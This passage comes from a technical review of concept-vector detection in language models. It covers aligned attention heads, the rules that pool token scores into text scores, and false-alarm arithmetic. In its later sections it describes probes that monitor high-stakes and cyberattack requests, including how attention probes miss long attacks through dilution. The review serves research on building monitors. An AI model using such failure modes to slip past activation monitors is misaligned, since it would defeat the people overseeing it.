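Goldberg and colleagues next removed aligned heads to see whether this moved the tail closer to the bulk. They used COCO for images and GoEmotions for text and, in each model, chose the depth with the most aligned heads. For each concept, they defined the tail as the 5 per cent of positions with the highest scores before the attention block, and the bulk as the positions between the 40th and 60th percentiles. They removed heads one after another, starting with the most aligned, and measured how much the gap between the mean scores of the tail and the bulk shrank just after the attention update. For comparison,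 they removed the same numbers of heads in 64 random orders.

The gap shrank more when the aligned heads were removed first in 80 of 83 concept-model pairs (58 from images and 25 from text). The three exceptions were "appliance", "electronic" and "TV" in CLIP. All three concepts followed the pattern in Llama, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

The result is consistent, but less surprising than it looks from the count, because the researchers chose heads whose weights write the concept direction when they receive it, and then measured scores along that direction. The pairs also aren't independent, because related concepts can share heads. The experiment does show that the heads have this effect on real inputs, with the attention patterns those inputs produce.

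The experiment tests the growth of gaps better than it tests the role of skew, because removing any head that stretches all gaps evenly would also shrink the distance from tail to bulk. Testing the skew condition would require comparing growth factors at different heights of the distribution, in texts with different amounts of skew. The measurement also stops after a single attention block, so it doesn't show how the tail builds up over many layers or whether the model's output is affected.

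### A simulation with constructed heads

The longer-term behaviour is easier to study in a purpose-built head. Goldberg and colleagues constructed heads that satisfy the equation exactly and applied them to 200 artificial tokens with 16-dimensional vectors. The starting scores were all positive, with a long upper tail to match the skew in real data. The researchers applied the same head 100 times and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

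With larger values of γ and λ, attention concentrated on the extremes sooner, and the other scores caught up with the top score sooner in relative terms. Gaps grew more strongly at first, until this evening-out took over. The next test held γ and λ at 0.1 and added noise designed to do as much harm as possible. Noise in the attention weights delayed the concentration, and noise in what the head writes delayed the evening-out. Together, they suppressed the growth of gaps and could temporarily reverse it.

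These runs confirm that the algebra describes a working attention head with full vectors. They don't provide evidence about trained models, because the alignment and the initial skew were built into the experiment.

### What the theory leaves out

Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain where the initial skew comes from. In text, it could plausibly come from the words themselves, since the vector for "furious" may point towards anger before any attention is applied. Feedforward blocks could add to the skew by recognising a phrase and writing the concept at its last token. However, the derivation treats anything a feedforward block writes along v as noise, even if that is the main way the model detects the concept. The researchers list richer interactions between the parts of a transformer as an open problem.

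The equation also lets every token attend to every other, which suits CLIP's image patches but not text in a decoder-only model. In the sentence about the late parcel, "was" (0.2) comes just before "furious" (4.0), and "when" (0.3) comes just after it. With γ = λ = 0.5 and attention restricted to the current and earlier tokens, one step raises "was" to 0.28 and "when" to 1.10. If "was" had started at 0.4, ahead of "when", it would still have ended up behind, so the theorem's result that no token overtakes another does not hold here. The noise bounds don't cover this case, because blocking a token amounts to an infinitely large error inside the softmax. If the mechanism operates in text, it should favour tokens at or after the words that express the concept.

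The equation also leaves out normalisation, and its scores grow without limit. Most current language models rescale each token's vector before the attention block uses it, which caps the scores that enter the softmax. Attention may therefore concentrate more slowly or less completely than the theory predicts. Tokens probably still even out, since *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) finds that they cluster in an idealised model that includes layer normalisation. But Rigollet shows that common normalisation schemes change how fast tokens draw together, so the number of layers for which a tail stays distinct will depend on the architecture.

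Finally, an aligned head amplifies a high score whether or not the concept is present. In the photograph of the dog in the car mirror, a head aligned with "person" would raise the dog's misleading "person" scores even further above the background's. The theory gives a reason why some tokens score higher than the rest, but it doesn't show that those tokens are reliable evidence for the concept.

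## Judging a whole text from its token scores

If the highest-scoring tokens are reliable evidence for a concept, they should show which texts contain it. Testing this requires one score per text, but a concept vector gives one score per token. An aggregation rule turns a text's token scores into a single number, and a threshold on that number gives a yes or no answer to whether the text contains the concept.

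### Five fixed rules

Goldberg and colleagues compare five rules that need no training beyond the concept vector and the threshold.

- The random-token rule takes the score of one token drawn at random. It serves as a low baseline, though attention spreads information so widely that even a random token may reveal something about the text.
- The last-token rule takes the score of the final token. In a decoder-only model, this is the only token that can draw on the whole text.
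- The mean rule averages the scores of all tokens.
- The summary-token rule scores a single vector that stands for the whole input. CLIP has a special token for this. Llama and Qwen have none for text, so the researchers average the vectors of all tokens and fit a separate concept vector to these averages.
- The maximum rule takes the highest score in the text.

In the sentence about the late parcel, the last token is "late", with an anger score of 0.3. The eight scores add up to 4.8, so the mean is 0.6. The maximum is 4.0, at "furious". Now suppose the writer adds eight more tokens about something else, all scoring zero.

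| Rule | Eight tokens | Sixteen tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The mean halves even though the text contains as much anger as before. The maximum stays the same, but it would also stay the same if the other fifteen tokens were all mildly angry.

On text, the summary-token rule is closer to the mean than its name suggests. Scoring the average vector gives the same number as averaging the scores:

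((z₁ + … + zₙ)/n)·v = (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n

The two rules would therefore agree on every text if they used the same concept vector at the same layer. They differ in the experiments because the summary rule has its own concept vector and can use another layer. Both rules average over all tokens.

Taking the maximum token score can give a different result from max pooling the token vectors and then scoring the pooled vector. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* describes the second kind of pooling, which builds a vector from the highest value of each entry across the tokens. For example, if two tokens have vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) and the concept vector is (1, 1), each token scores 2, so the maximum score is 2. The pooled vector is (2, 2), which scores 4, more than any token in the text. Two studies that report "max pooling" may therefore have computed different things.

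### The maximum against the alternatives

For each concept and each rule, Goldberg and colleagues chose the layer and the threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data, and then measured F1 on test data. No rule therefore had to work at a layer that suited another. They also asked the model directly, with the question "Is the concept of c present in the following?", and counted only "Yes" as a detection. These are the results on text for Llama, with concept vectors from linear separators:

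| Dataset | Random token | Last token | Mean | Summary token | Direct question | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Each figure is an average over the concepts in the dataset, weighted by how often they occur, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.02 to 0.03 on either side. The maximum leads the best alternative by 9 to 12 points, which is well outside these intervals. The best alternative is always the summary token, which on text is an average of all tokens. On images, the maximum leads by 14 points on COCO, 11 on Pascal and 5 on OpenSurfaces.

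The researchers call the best-performing detector SuperActivator-based. It is the ordinary rule of comparing a text's maximum token score to a threshold, because the maximum reaches the threshold exactly when at least one token does. Earlier work had already used this rule to detect concepts, and the researchers' new claim is about why it should work.

The maximum scored highest in 23 of the 24 combinations of two models, four ways of building the concept vectors, and these three text datasets. The exception was PERSUADE with Qwen and separators trained on clusters, where the direct question scored 0.49 and the maximum 0.48. The size of the maximum's lead varied. On El Capitan with Llama and vectors built from means, it scored 0.53 and the direct question 0.51, a difference within the margin of error. The combinations also share the same texts and the same 25 concepts, so their results are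 far from independent.

The absolute scores are modest. A detector would get an F1 of 0.45, the score on GoEmotions, if it found 45 per cent of the comments with an emotion and was right about 45 per cent of the comments it flagged. A detector that flags every text has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of texts with the concept, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), or 0.40 if a quarter of the texts contain the concept. The score of 0.42 for a random token on PERSUADE may therefore reflect hardly any information about counterclaims. The direct question's low score may be partly due to its bare wording, which doesn't explain what counts as a counterclaim.

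### Effects of neutral filler

The neutral sentences that GPT-4o added to the GoEmotions comments and iSarcasm tweets favour a rule that looks for one strong token. This filler lowers the mean of a text with the concept, as the eight zeros did, but does not change the maximum. It is also more neutral than the text around a real comment would be. For GoEmotions, the prompt forbade any emotion outside the labelled comment, and a second prompt was used to pick the best of five drafts, with neutrality as the first criterion. Someone who writes one angry sentence online will often write another, which would help a rule that uses the mean.

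The last-token rule has its own disadvantage on GoEmotions. Only one of the three layouts ends with the emotional comment, and the researchers used it a quarter of the time. In the other texts, the last token is filler, so it can reveal the emotion only if attention has carried that information there.

The maximum also did best on PERSUADE and El Capitan, which contain no filler, so filler can't explain its whole advantage. But their labels are local too, and the datasets contain few concepts that apply to a text as a whole.

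On iSarcasm, the maximum token score performed best in one of eight combinations of model and concept vector, with 0.918 against 0.905 for the last token. The summary token performed best in four, the last token in two and the mean in one. In four of the seven combinations where the maximum did not perform best, the intervals overlap. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that artefacts of the synthetic data are responsible, but they say the cause is unclear.

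The construction of the negative examples may be one cause. Each sarcastic sample contains a tweet that a person wrote, surrounded by filler from GPT-4o. For the matching non-sarcastic sample, GPT-4o wrote the entire post from a sincere paraphrase, under instructions to be strictly literal. The two kinds of text may therefore differ in style throughout, and a rule that uses the whole text could exploit that difference. If so, the result is weak evidence of how Llama or Qwen represents sarcasm. It still shows that the maximum does not always outperform other rules on data with a short labelled span in neutral surroundings, where it should do best.

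### Other concepts and other directions

The maximum does worse than the last token for some concepts that extend over a text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared the two rules on true and false answers to questions and on positive and negative Yelp reviews, using three chat models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The last token separated the classes better for both concepts in all three models. The comparison somewhat favors the last token, because the researchers fitted the directions to last-token vectors and then applied them to all the other tokens. Goldberg and colleagues fitted theirs to token vectors throughout the text, which suits the maximum better.

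In the truthfulness experiment, the maximum can also fail to distinguish a true answer from a false one. Each text is a question followed by one answer, and in a decoder-only model the vectors at the question's tokens are the same whichever answer follows. If the highest score falls within the question in both texts, they get the same maximum. The score at the last token can still differ because that token comes after the answer.

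The best rule can also differ between concepts from a single field. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* looked for environmental, social and governance content, three categories that investors use to assess companies. The last token worked best for environmental content, and max pooling for the other two. The researchers suggest that max pooling may help on these harder tasks by picking up the few strong signals present.

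The strongest support for max pooling from outside the main study comes from detecting errors in long answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trained detectors to recognise answers containing hallucinations, meaning invented or false statements, using labels for whole answers but not for tokens. It measured the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen answer with a hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen answer without one. Max pooling beat mean pooling in all six conditions (three models, each with answers of up to 256 or 1,024 tokens). With longer answers, its lead grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points for Mistral-Nemo and from 2.8 to 4.6 for a model with 70 billion parameters, but shrank from 1.3 to 1.0 for the third model. A false statement usually takes up a small part of a long answer, so dilution should hurt mean pooling on this task.

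Sparse autoencoder features behave differently from concept vectors. Goldberg and colleagues tested features from one layer of Gemma, a Google language model, on text and found that the maximum and the mean were nearly equal.

| Dataset | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.417 | 0.428 |
| El Capitan | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| GoEmotions | 0.386 | 0.389 |

They suggest that the penalty on activity during training suppresses weak responses and shrinks strong ones, which would reduce the contrast between high and middling scores. The zeros may also matter. If a feature is zero on every token of every calm text, a threshold just above zero classifies every text the same way under both rules, because the mean of non-negative numbers is positive exactly when their maximum is. On PERSUADE, the tie may only mean that no feature detects the concepts well, since a random token scores 0.402 there.

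### The tail-fraction sweep

Goldberg and colleagues varied the tail fraction δ under the maximum rule to find out how much of the tail is useful. They set the threshold at the (1 − δ) quantile of the scores of in-concept tokens in the validation data, so that a fraction δ of these tokens passes. A text counts as containing the concept if its highest-scoring token reaches the threshold.

With each concept at its best layer, F1 generally peaked at a δ between 5 and 10 per cent and fell sharply as δ increased further. This held for every combination of model and dataset, for both images and text. The choice of δ made little difference for the sparse autoencoder features.

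The researchers also tried a single δ of 10 per cent for all concepts, which avoids tuning each one separately. On text, with Llama and linear separators, it gave these results:

| Dataset | Best other rule | Maximum, tuned | Maximum, δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.551 | 0.639 | 0.516 |
| El Capitan | 0.580 | 0.696 | 0.625 |
| GoEmotions | 0.348 | 0.449 | 0.459 |
| iSarcasm | 0.905 | 0.918 | 0.918 |

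Across eight datasets, four of them image datasets, the fixed rule beat the best other rule on seven. On PERSUADE, it scored 12 points lower than the tuned version and also scored below the summary token. PERSUADE is one of the two datasets with natural text, so a fixed 10 per cent is a reasonable starting point for a new concept but not a safe setting.

The fixed rule also needs more detailed labels than tuning the threshold does. Computing the quantile requires knowing which tokens are in-concept, while tuning requires only a label for each text. Someone with enough labelled texts for tuning gains little from fixing δ.

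### False alarms in long texts

The longer a text is, the more likely at least one of its tokens is to score high by chance. If 2 per cent of tokens in calm texts exceed the threshold, and token scores are independent, a calm text of n tokens will produce a false alarm with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Tokens in the text | Chance of a false alarm at 2% per token | Rate per token that gives 2% per text |
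|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 87% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.002% |

A threshold that looks strict for single tokens can therefore be useless for whole texts. The rate for real tokens is probably lower because they aren't independent, but we can't work out how much lower from the token scores of a mixed sample, since that depends on how the high scores cluster. The threshold has to be based on the maximum scores of whole texts that lack the concept and are about as long as those the detector will run on. There also have to be enough of these texts, because a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent among 100 calm texts rests on only two of them.

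Text length may explain why the fixed 10 per cent rule fails on PERSUADE. The rule sets its threshold from the scores of in-concept tokens, regardless of how many other tokens a text contains. The essays can be up to 800 words long, so an essay without a counterclaim has hundreds of chances to exceed the threshold. Tuning can raise the threshold to compensate. Goldberg and colleagues don't test this explanation.

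Unlike the maximum, the mean gives more false alarms on shorter texts. If token scores in calm texts vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 100 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.1, and a threshold of 0.205 flags 2 per cent of calm texts. The mean of 10 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.32, so the same threshold flags 26 per cent. A threshold set on essays will therefore give too many false alarms when applied to the mean scores of tweets. With maximum scores, this happens when a threshold set on tweets is applied to essays.

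Text length can also inflate an experiment's results. If the texts that contain a concept are longer than the others, their maximum scores will be higher even for a direction that has nothing to do with the concept. Essays with a counterclaim and a rebuttal, for example, may well be longer than essays without them. One simple check is to measure how well token count alone predicts the label. Another is to apply the maximum rule to random directions.

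Trained detectors also make errors on long texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes with learned attention weights raise too many false alarms in long contexts. After training, it replaces the weighted average with a maximum, so that a long harmless context doesn't dilute the score of a short harmful passage.

### Is the bulk only noise?

Goldberg and colleagues conclude that including tokens beyond the top 5 to 10 per cent of the in-concept distribution adds noise and makes detection worse. Their measurements support this for the maximum rule, but they don't show that tokens in the bulk carry no evidence, because the sweep only lowers the threshold that a single token has to reach and never adds up weak scores. If the highest token score in two texts is 1.5, both get the same verdict at every value of δ, even if one text has fifty tokens with that score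 and the other has only one.

The drop in F1 would occur even if the admitted tokens were informative. Suppose that, for some concept, 30 per cent of in-concept tokens and 2 per cent of calm tokens exceed a threshold. A token above it is then fifteen times as common inside the concept as outside, which is considerable evidence. But at δ = 30 per cent, the maximum rule flags any text with even one such token, even if its score is only moderately high, so it would flag 87 per cent of calm texts with 100 independent tokens.

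We can calculate the effect of adding up weak evidence in a simple case. Suppose each calm text has 100 tokens whose scores are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mean score of such a text has a standard deviation of 0.1. Its maximum score is about 2.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.43.

In the diffuse case, the concept raises every token's score by 0.3, so the mean and the maximum both rise by 0.3. This is 3 standard deviations for the mean but only about 0.7 for the maximum. In the concentrated case, the concept raises one token's score by 4 and leaves the rest unchanged. The mean rises by 4/100 = 0.04, or 0.4 standard deviations. The maximum rises by about 1.5 on average, or roughly 3.5 standard deviations.

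If each rule has a threshold that gives false alarms in 2 per cent of calm texts, they detect the concept this often:

| How the concept appears | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Every token raised by 0.3 | 83% | 6% |
| One token raised by 4 | 5% | 68% |

Each rule barely detects what the other finds. In the diffuse case, only about 4 per cent of in-concept tokens score above the 98th percentile of calm tokens, compared with the 2 per cent expected by chance. The count that Goldberg and colleagues use to compare in-concept and out-of-concept tokens would make this concept look almost entirely like noise, but the mean detects it in five out of six texts.

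Statistical theory gives the best rule for each case. For independent scores with this kind of noise, the strongest test compares how probable the scores are with and without the concept. If every token rises by μ, the ratio of the two probabilities is

exp(Σ (μsᵢ − μ²/2))

For texts of a given length, it depends on the scores only through their sum, so the mean rule is the best possible. If a single token at an unknown position rises by μ, the ratio becomes

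(1/n) Σ exp(μsᵢ − μ²/2)

With μ = 4, a token with a score of 4 contributes e⁸, or about 3,000, to this sum before the division by n, and a token with a score of 0.3 contributes about 0.001. The sum depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring token, so taking the maximum is close to the best rule. The rule that performs best in an experiment is therefore evidence about how the concept is spread over the tokens of those texts.

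The maximum compares better with the mean on real text than the diffuse case suggests, because tokens in one text share influences such as topic and style. Suppose the scores of any two tokens have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the mean is then (1 + 99 × 0.1)/100 = 0.109, and its standard deviation is 0.33 instead of 0.1. A rise of 0.3 in every token's score now moves the mean by only 0.9 standard deviations. The same rise moves the maximum by about 0.6 standard deviations, slightly less than the 0.7 without correlation. A weak correlation removes most of the mean's advantage because noise that all the tokens share doesn't average out. The maximum could therefore beat the mean on real text even if many tokens in the bulk carry some evidence.

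In the datasets of the main study, the concept also covers only part of most texts. If the rise of 0.3 affects 20 of 100 independent tokens, the mean rises by 0.06, or 0.6 standard deviations. Averaging over only the labelled span would raise the mean by 0.3, or about 1.3 standard deviations, but a detector has no label showing where the span is.

The fact that the maximum outperforms the mean therefore doesn't settle whether the bulk of the scores carries information. A more direct test would remove the tokens above the SuperActivator threshold from every text and check whether the mean of the remaining scores still predicts the label. The test would have to drop the same number of top tokens from texts with and without the concept, so that the removal itself doesn't create a difference between them. If the mean no longer predicted the label, this would support the claim that the bulk is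 noise, at least for that concept vector.

Some fixed rules lie between taking the mean and taking the maximum. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes one from earlier work that averages the scores in every window of a fixed number of neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. In the parcel sentence, the best window of three tokens is "was furious when", with an average of 1.5. Adding eight tokens that score zero to the end would not change this. The rule suits a concept that slightly raises the scores across a whole passage. If 16 neighbouring tokens out of 100 each rise by 1, the mean of the text rises by 1.6 of its standard deviations, while the average over those 16 tokens rises by 4 of its own. Some of this advantage is lost because the rule takes the highest of 85 windows, and a text without the concept also has 85 chances to produce a high average. A window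 of one token gives the maximum and a window as long as the text gives the mean, so choosing the length means guessing how many neighbouring tokens carry the evidence.

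## Learning which tokens to weigh

The window rule and other rules between the mean and the maximum have a setting that someone must choose in advance. An attention probe instead learns from labelled texts how much weight to give each token.

### Averages that favour high scores

A top-k average uses the k highest scores in a text, wherever they occur:

(s₍₁₎ + s₍₂₎ + … + s₍ₖ₎)/k

Here s₍₁₎ is the highest score, s₍₂₎ the next highest, and so on. Setting k = 1 gives the maximum, and setting k to the number of tokens gives the mean. The two highest scores in the sentence about the late parcel are 4.0 and 0.3, so k = 2 gives 2.15. The rule suits a concept that appears in several scattered words, which no single window would cover. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, includes a method that uses a top-k average to set how strongly to add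 a concept vector to the model's vectors. For detection, the paper uses the maximum.

A softmax-weighted average includes every token but gives more weight to higher scores:

score of the text = Σ wᵢ sᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/φ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/φ)

The constant φ is the temperature. When it is very large, every sᵢ/φ is close to zero, so the weights are nearly equal and the result is close to the mean. As φ falls towards zero, the highest score takes nearly all the weight. The parcel sentence has a mean of 0.6 and a maximum of 4.0, and the temperature moves its score from one to the other:

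| Temperature φ | Weight on "furious" | Score of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 0.62 |
| 5 | 24% | 1.04 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.06 |
| 1 | 87% | 3.51 |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 3.99 |

The effect of a temperature φ depends on the size of the scores and the length of the text. Doubling every score changes the weights exactly as halving φ does, so φ = 5 can give a text score close to the mean token score for one probe and close to the maximum for another. Adding 992 tokens that score zero lowers the weight on "furious" at φ = 1 from 87 to 5 per cent, and the score of the text from 3.51 to 0.21.

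The window rule, also called the rolling-window maximum, avoids this dilution. With a window of m tokens, its formula is

max over i of (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁ + … + sᵢ₊ₘ₋₁)/m

A related rule in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses a running average, eⱼ = ½sⱼ + ½eⱼ₋₁, and takes its highest value. Each token's influence halves with every token that follows. In the parcel sentence, the running average peaks at "furious", with a value of 2.06.

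### Weights from a second vector

In the softmax rule, a token's score determines both what it contributes and how much it counts. An attention probe separates the two by learning a second vector, q, alongside the concept direction v:

score of the text = Σ aᵢ (v·zᵢ), with aᵢ = exp(q·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·zⱼ)

When q = v/φ, this formula is the same as the softmax rule. A separate q lets a token score high for the concept but receive little weight. For example, a probe for the writer's own anger could learn to ignore angry words inside quotations, if the model's vectors encode that the words are quoted. The formula resembles the one used in the model's own attention heads, but the probe is a separate classifier that reads the model's vectors without changing them.

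The probes for Gemini, Google's language model, are larger. They first transform each token's vector with a small network, then sum the outputs of ten heads, each with its own q and v.

### Which tokens the probe learns from

The scores also depend on the tokens used in training. The easiest choice is to give every token the label of its text, as Wu and colleagues do for their linear probe. They use 144 training texts for each concept, half positive and half negative. GPT-4o-mini writes the positive texts by answering an instruction and including the concept in its answer, while the model under study writes the negative texts by answering normally. Every token in a positive text counts as a positive example, even if it is a word that any answer would contain.

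Suppose a positive text has 100 tokens, of which 10 express the concept. The other 90 then have the wrong label. If they look just like tokens from negative texts, the difference of means still points in the right direction but is only a tenth as long:

0.1 × concept mean + 0.9 × ordinary mean − ordinary mean = 0.1 × (concept mean − ordinary mean)

However, if the positive texts also differ in topic, for example because they are about hotels, the 90 other tokens give this difference a weight of 0.9, nine times that of the concept. Inherited labels therefore work best when the positive and negative texts differ in little except the concept.

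For a linear probe, the wrong labels mainly affect the ordinary tokens. If a positive text has 10 concept tokens and 90 ordinary ones, and a negative text has 100 ordinary tokens, then 90 of the 190 ordinary tokens are labelled positive. The best estimate of the probability that an ordinary token is labelled positive is therefore 47 per cent instead of zero. The concept tokens are always labelled positive, so the probe can still rank them highest. This may help to explain why simple methods did well in *AxBench*, where difference-in-means vectors were among the best at detecting concepts and sparse autoencoder features were not competitive. *AxBench* used the maximum token score for every method, so its results don't show whether another rule would have worked better.

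Training only on labelled spans, as Goldberg and colleagues do for their positive examples, removes most of the wrong labels, but someone has to mark the spans. Training on the final token needs only a label for each text, but 144 texts then provide only 144 vectors, and a final vector is useful only if the model has carried information about the concept to that position.

Another approach is to train the probe through the pooling rule, comparing a single score for the whole text with the text's label. The rule then also determines which tokens shape v. In an attention probe, a small change in v changes the text's score in proportion to Σ aᵢ zᵢ, so a token with 40 per cent of the weight contributes 40 per cent of that sum. The mean weights all tokens equally, while the maximum uses only the highest-scoring token. If that is the wrong token in a positive text, training pushes its score even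 higher.

Comparing probes trained in this way therefore measures the combined effect of pooling and training. *PoolBench* is designed to separate the two by using the same concept-vector method, texts and layer for every pooling rule. Its paired passages can differ in length by at most 25 tokens.

### Comparisons on shorter texts

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six rules for recognising conversations that could lead to significant harm. They trained a probe with each rule on vectors from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training texts, which ranged from about 20 to 200 words. The test data came from six other sources, including medical records and requests to use software tools. GPT-4o labelled the test data, and the researchers checked a subset of the labels against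 human judgements.

The attention, softmax (temperature 5) and mean probes performed best, with only small differences between them. Attention led on the development data, with a mean area under the ROC curve above 0.95, but softmax was slightly ahead on the test data. The last-token probe consistently did poorly. The maximum and rolling-window maximum (40 tokens) probes nearly matched the best probes on a set of doctor–patient dialogues, but were less consistent elsewhere.

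McKenzie and colleagues think judging the stakes often requires context from every token. This would explain why the mean did better here than in the main study, where the labels cover a short span. But the mean may also have done better because a strong token is diluted much less in a text of 200 words than in a long document, or because the maximum probe learned from only one token per text at each step. The comparison doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

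With small training sets, the mean was the strongest rule, and the attention and softmax probes needed more data to overtake it. Llama's vectors have 8,192 entries, so an attention probe learns about 16,000 numbers and a mean probe about 8,000. But the softmax probe learns no more numbers than the mean probe, so the number of parameters can't be the whole reason. Perhaps the weighted rules struggle because their weights depend on vectors that training has not yet settled.

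The source of the data also mattered. Adding only 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved performance significantly, and the synthetic texts still helped when 256 such examples were available. Someone with a few dozen labelled texts should therefore start with the mean and test learned weights against it.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested probes on GPT-4o with four tasks: detecting harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. On the model's ordinary vectors, using the last token worked better than max pooling and substantially better than averaging length-normalised vectors over all tokens.

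Tillman and Mossing max-pooled the token vectors entry by entry before applying a classifier, so they didn't test the rule of taking the highest concept score. The entries of ordinary vectors have no clear meaning on their own, and taking the maximum discards large negative values. With sparse autoencoder features, a high value usually means that the feature is present somewhere in the text, and the pooled vector can combine a feature for threats from one token with one for insults from another. With these features, max pooling worked substantially better than using the last token, except for sentiment. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the last token already contains most of the information about sentiment and that the other tokens mainly add noise.

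They also tried to make the last token more informative by adding a question after the passage, such as whether it contained violence. They then trained a probe on the final token of the extended text, where the model's own attention heads could gather the relevant information. This was generally the best method with few labelled examples, and it was comparable to max-pooled features with more data. Using it for monitoring requires an extra run of the model, whereas an ordinary probe reuses vectors the model has already computed.

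### Prompts of nearly a million tokens

Learned weights can fail on texts much longer than those in the training data. For a single token to hold half the weight among 10,000 tokens, its q·z must be about 9.2 higher than every other token's. In a text of a million tokens, the same lead gives it only 1 per cent of the weight.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested this on requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes only on shorter texts, in which the single-message attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. They made the long test prompts by combining requests with code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They set thresholds on short validation prompts, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

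| Probe and pooling rule | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of running average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in testing | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Maximum in training and testing | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

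The ordinary attention probe missed only about 10 per cent of short attacks. On long inputs, it missed most attacks and raised no false alarms on harmless prompts, as expected from dilution. This contradicts the paper's text, which says that the probe raises too many false alarms on long inputs.

The maximum in the table is the sum of each head's maximum. Switching to it only after training removed the misses but caused false alarms on 44 per cent of the harmless prompts. Using it during training as well reduced the false alarms to 8 per cent. So the tokens a probe learns from matter even when the rule applied to new texts stays the same.

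The windowed version kept both errors low without any long training prompts. For each window of ten tokens, it computes

Σ aⱼ (v·zⱼ) / Σ aⱼ

with both sums running only over the window, and it then takes the highest result. The weights aⱼ originally share a denominator that covers the whole text, but this cancels in the fraction. Harmless code outside the window therefore can't dilute a high score inside it, although a longer text still has more windows in which a high score can occur by chance.

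Training directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the vectors didn't fit in the processors' memory. Small differences between the best methods mean little, because they amount to only a few prompts. Most of the reported miss rates match whole numbers of prompts out of 231, so 3.03 and 1.73 per cent would be seven and four missed attacks. The linear mean probe may also have done better with different training settings, since the researchers had tuned theirs for larger probes.

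They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps those that score well. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs. Both designs the researchers selected for further tests used something like the sum of maxima.

The ordinary attention probe did very well when the training and test texts came from the same source. On nine public datasets, using the base version of Gemma 2 9B, its median area under the ROC curve was 0.983. The windowed version reached 0.979, or 0.976 with the maximum at test time, and a logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.951. The attention probe's lead over the regression is partly due to the small network inside the probe, not just to pooling. Attention weights are a good choice when plenty of training data resembles the new texts in both length and subject. If the new texts may be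 much longer, a window or a maximum is safer.

### Reading the weights

An attention probe gives each token a weight, and readers may take these weights as an explanation. McKenzie and colleagues display them alongside the concept scores v·z. In one example, "money" and "launder" have high scores and high weights, and the probe classifies the text as high-stakes. In another, "jammer" has a high score, but most of the weight goes to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classifies the text as low-stakes.

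Some invented numbers show why a reader needs both columns.

| Token | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| jammer | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| research | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| purposes | 0.4 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

The contributions add up to the text's score of −0.5, so they fully account for how the probe combined the tokens. A reader who looked only at the weights would pick out "research", while one who looked only at the scores would pick out "jammer". If the probe has several heads, a token's total contribution is the sum of its contributions from all heads.

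The weights explain the probe's output, but they may not identify the words behind it. The vector at "purposes" can contain information from anywhere earlier in the text. If two tokens carry the same information, retraining the probe may shift weight from one to the other without changing its output. The weights also don't show whether the model itself relies on those tokens, because the researchers trained the probe separately from the model.

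One way to check a word's effect on a probe's verdict is to remove the word. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes. When they removed "emergency", the verdict changed to low-stakes. The word affected the verdict, but removing it also changed the vectors of the tokens after it, so the test doesn't show which tokens' vectors led to the high-stakes verdict.

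## Locating the concept and testing whether the model uses it there

McKenzie and colleagues used a simple form of attribution when they deleted "emergency" from a question and saw their probe's output change. Attribution methods score each input token by how much it contributes to a chosen quantity, called the target. For a concept vector, the usual target is how closely the text's internal vectors align with it. Goldberg and colleagues located concepts more accurately when they built the target from each text's own SuperActivators instead of the concept vector. The resulting scores show which tokens make the internal vectors resemble the target. To find out whether the model uses the concept at those tokens, researchers have to change the vectors and observe the model's output.

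### Attribution to an internal target

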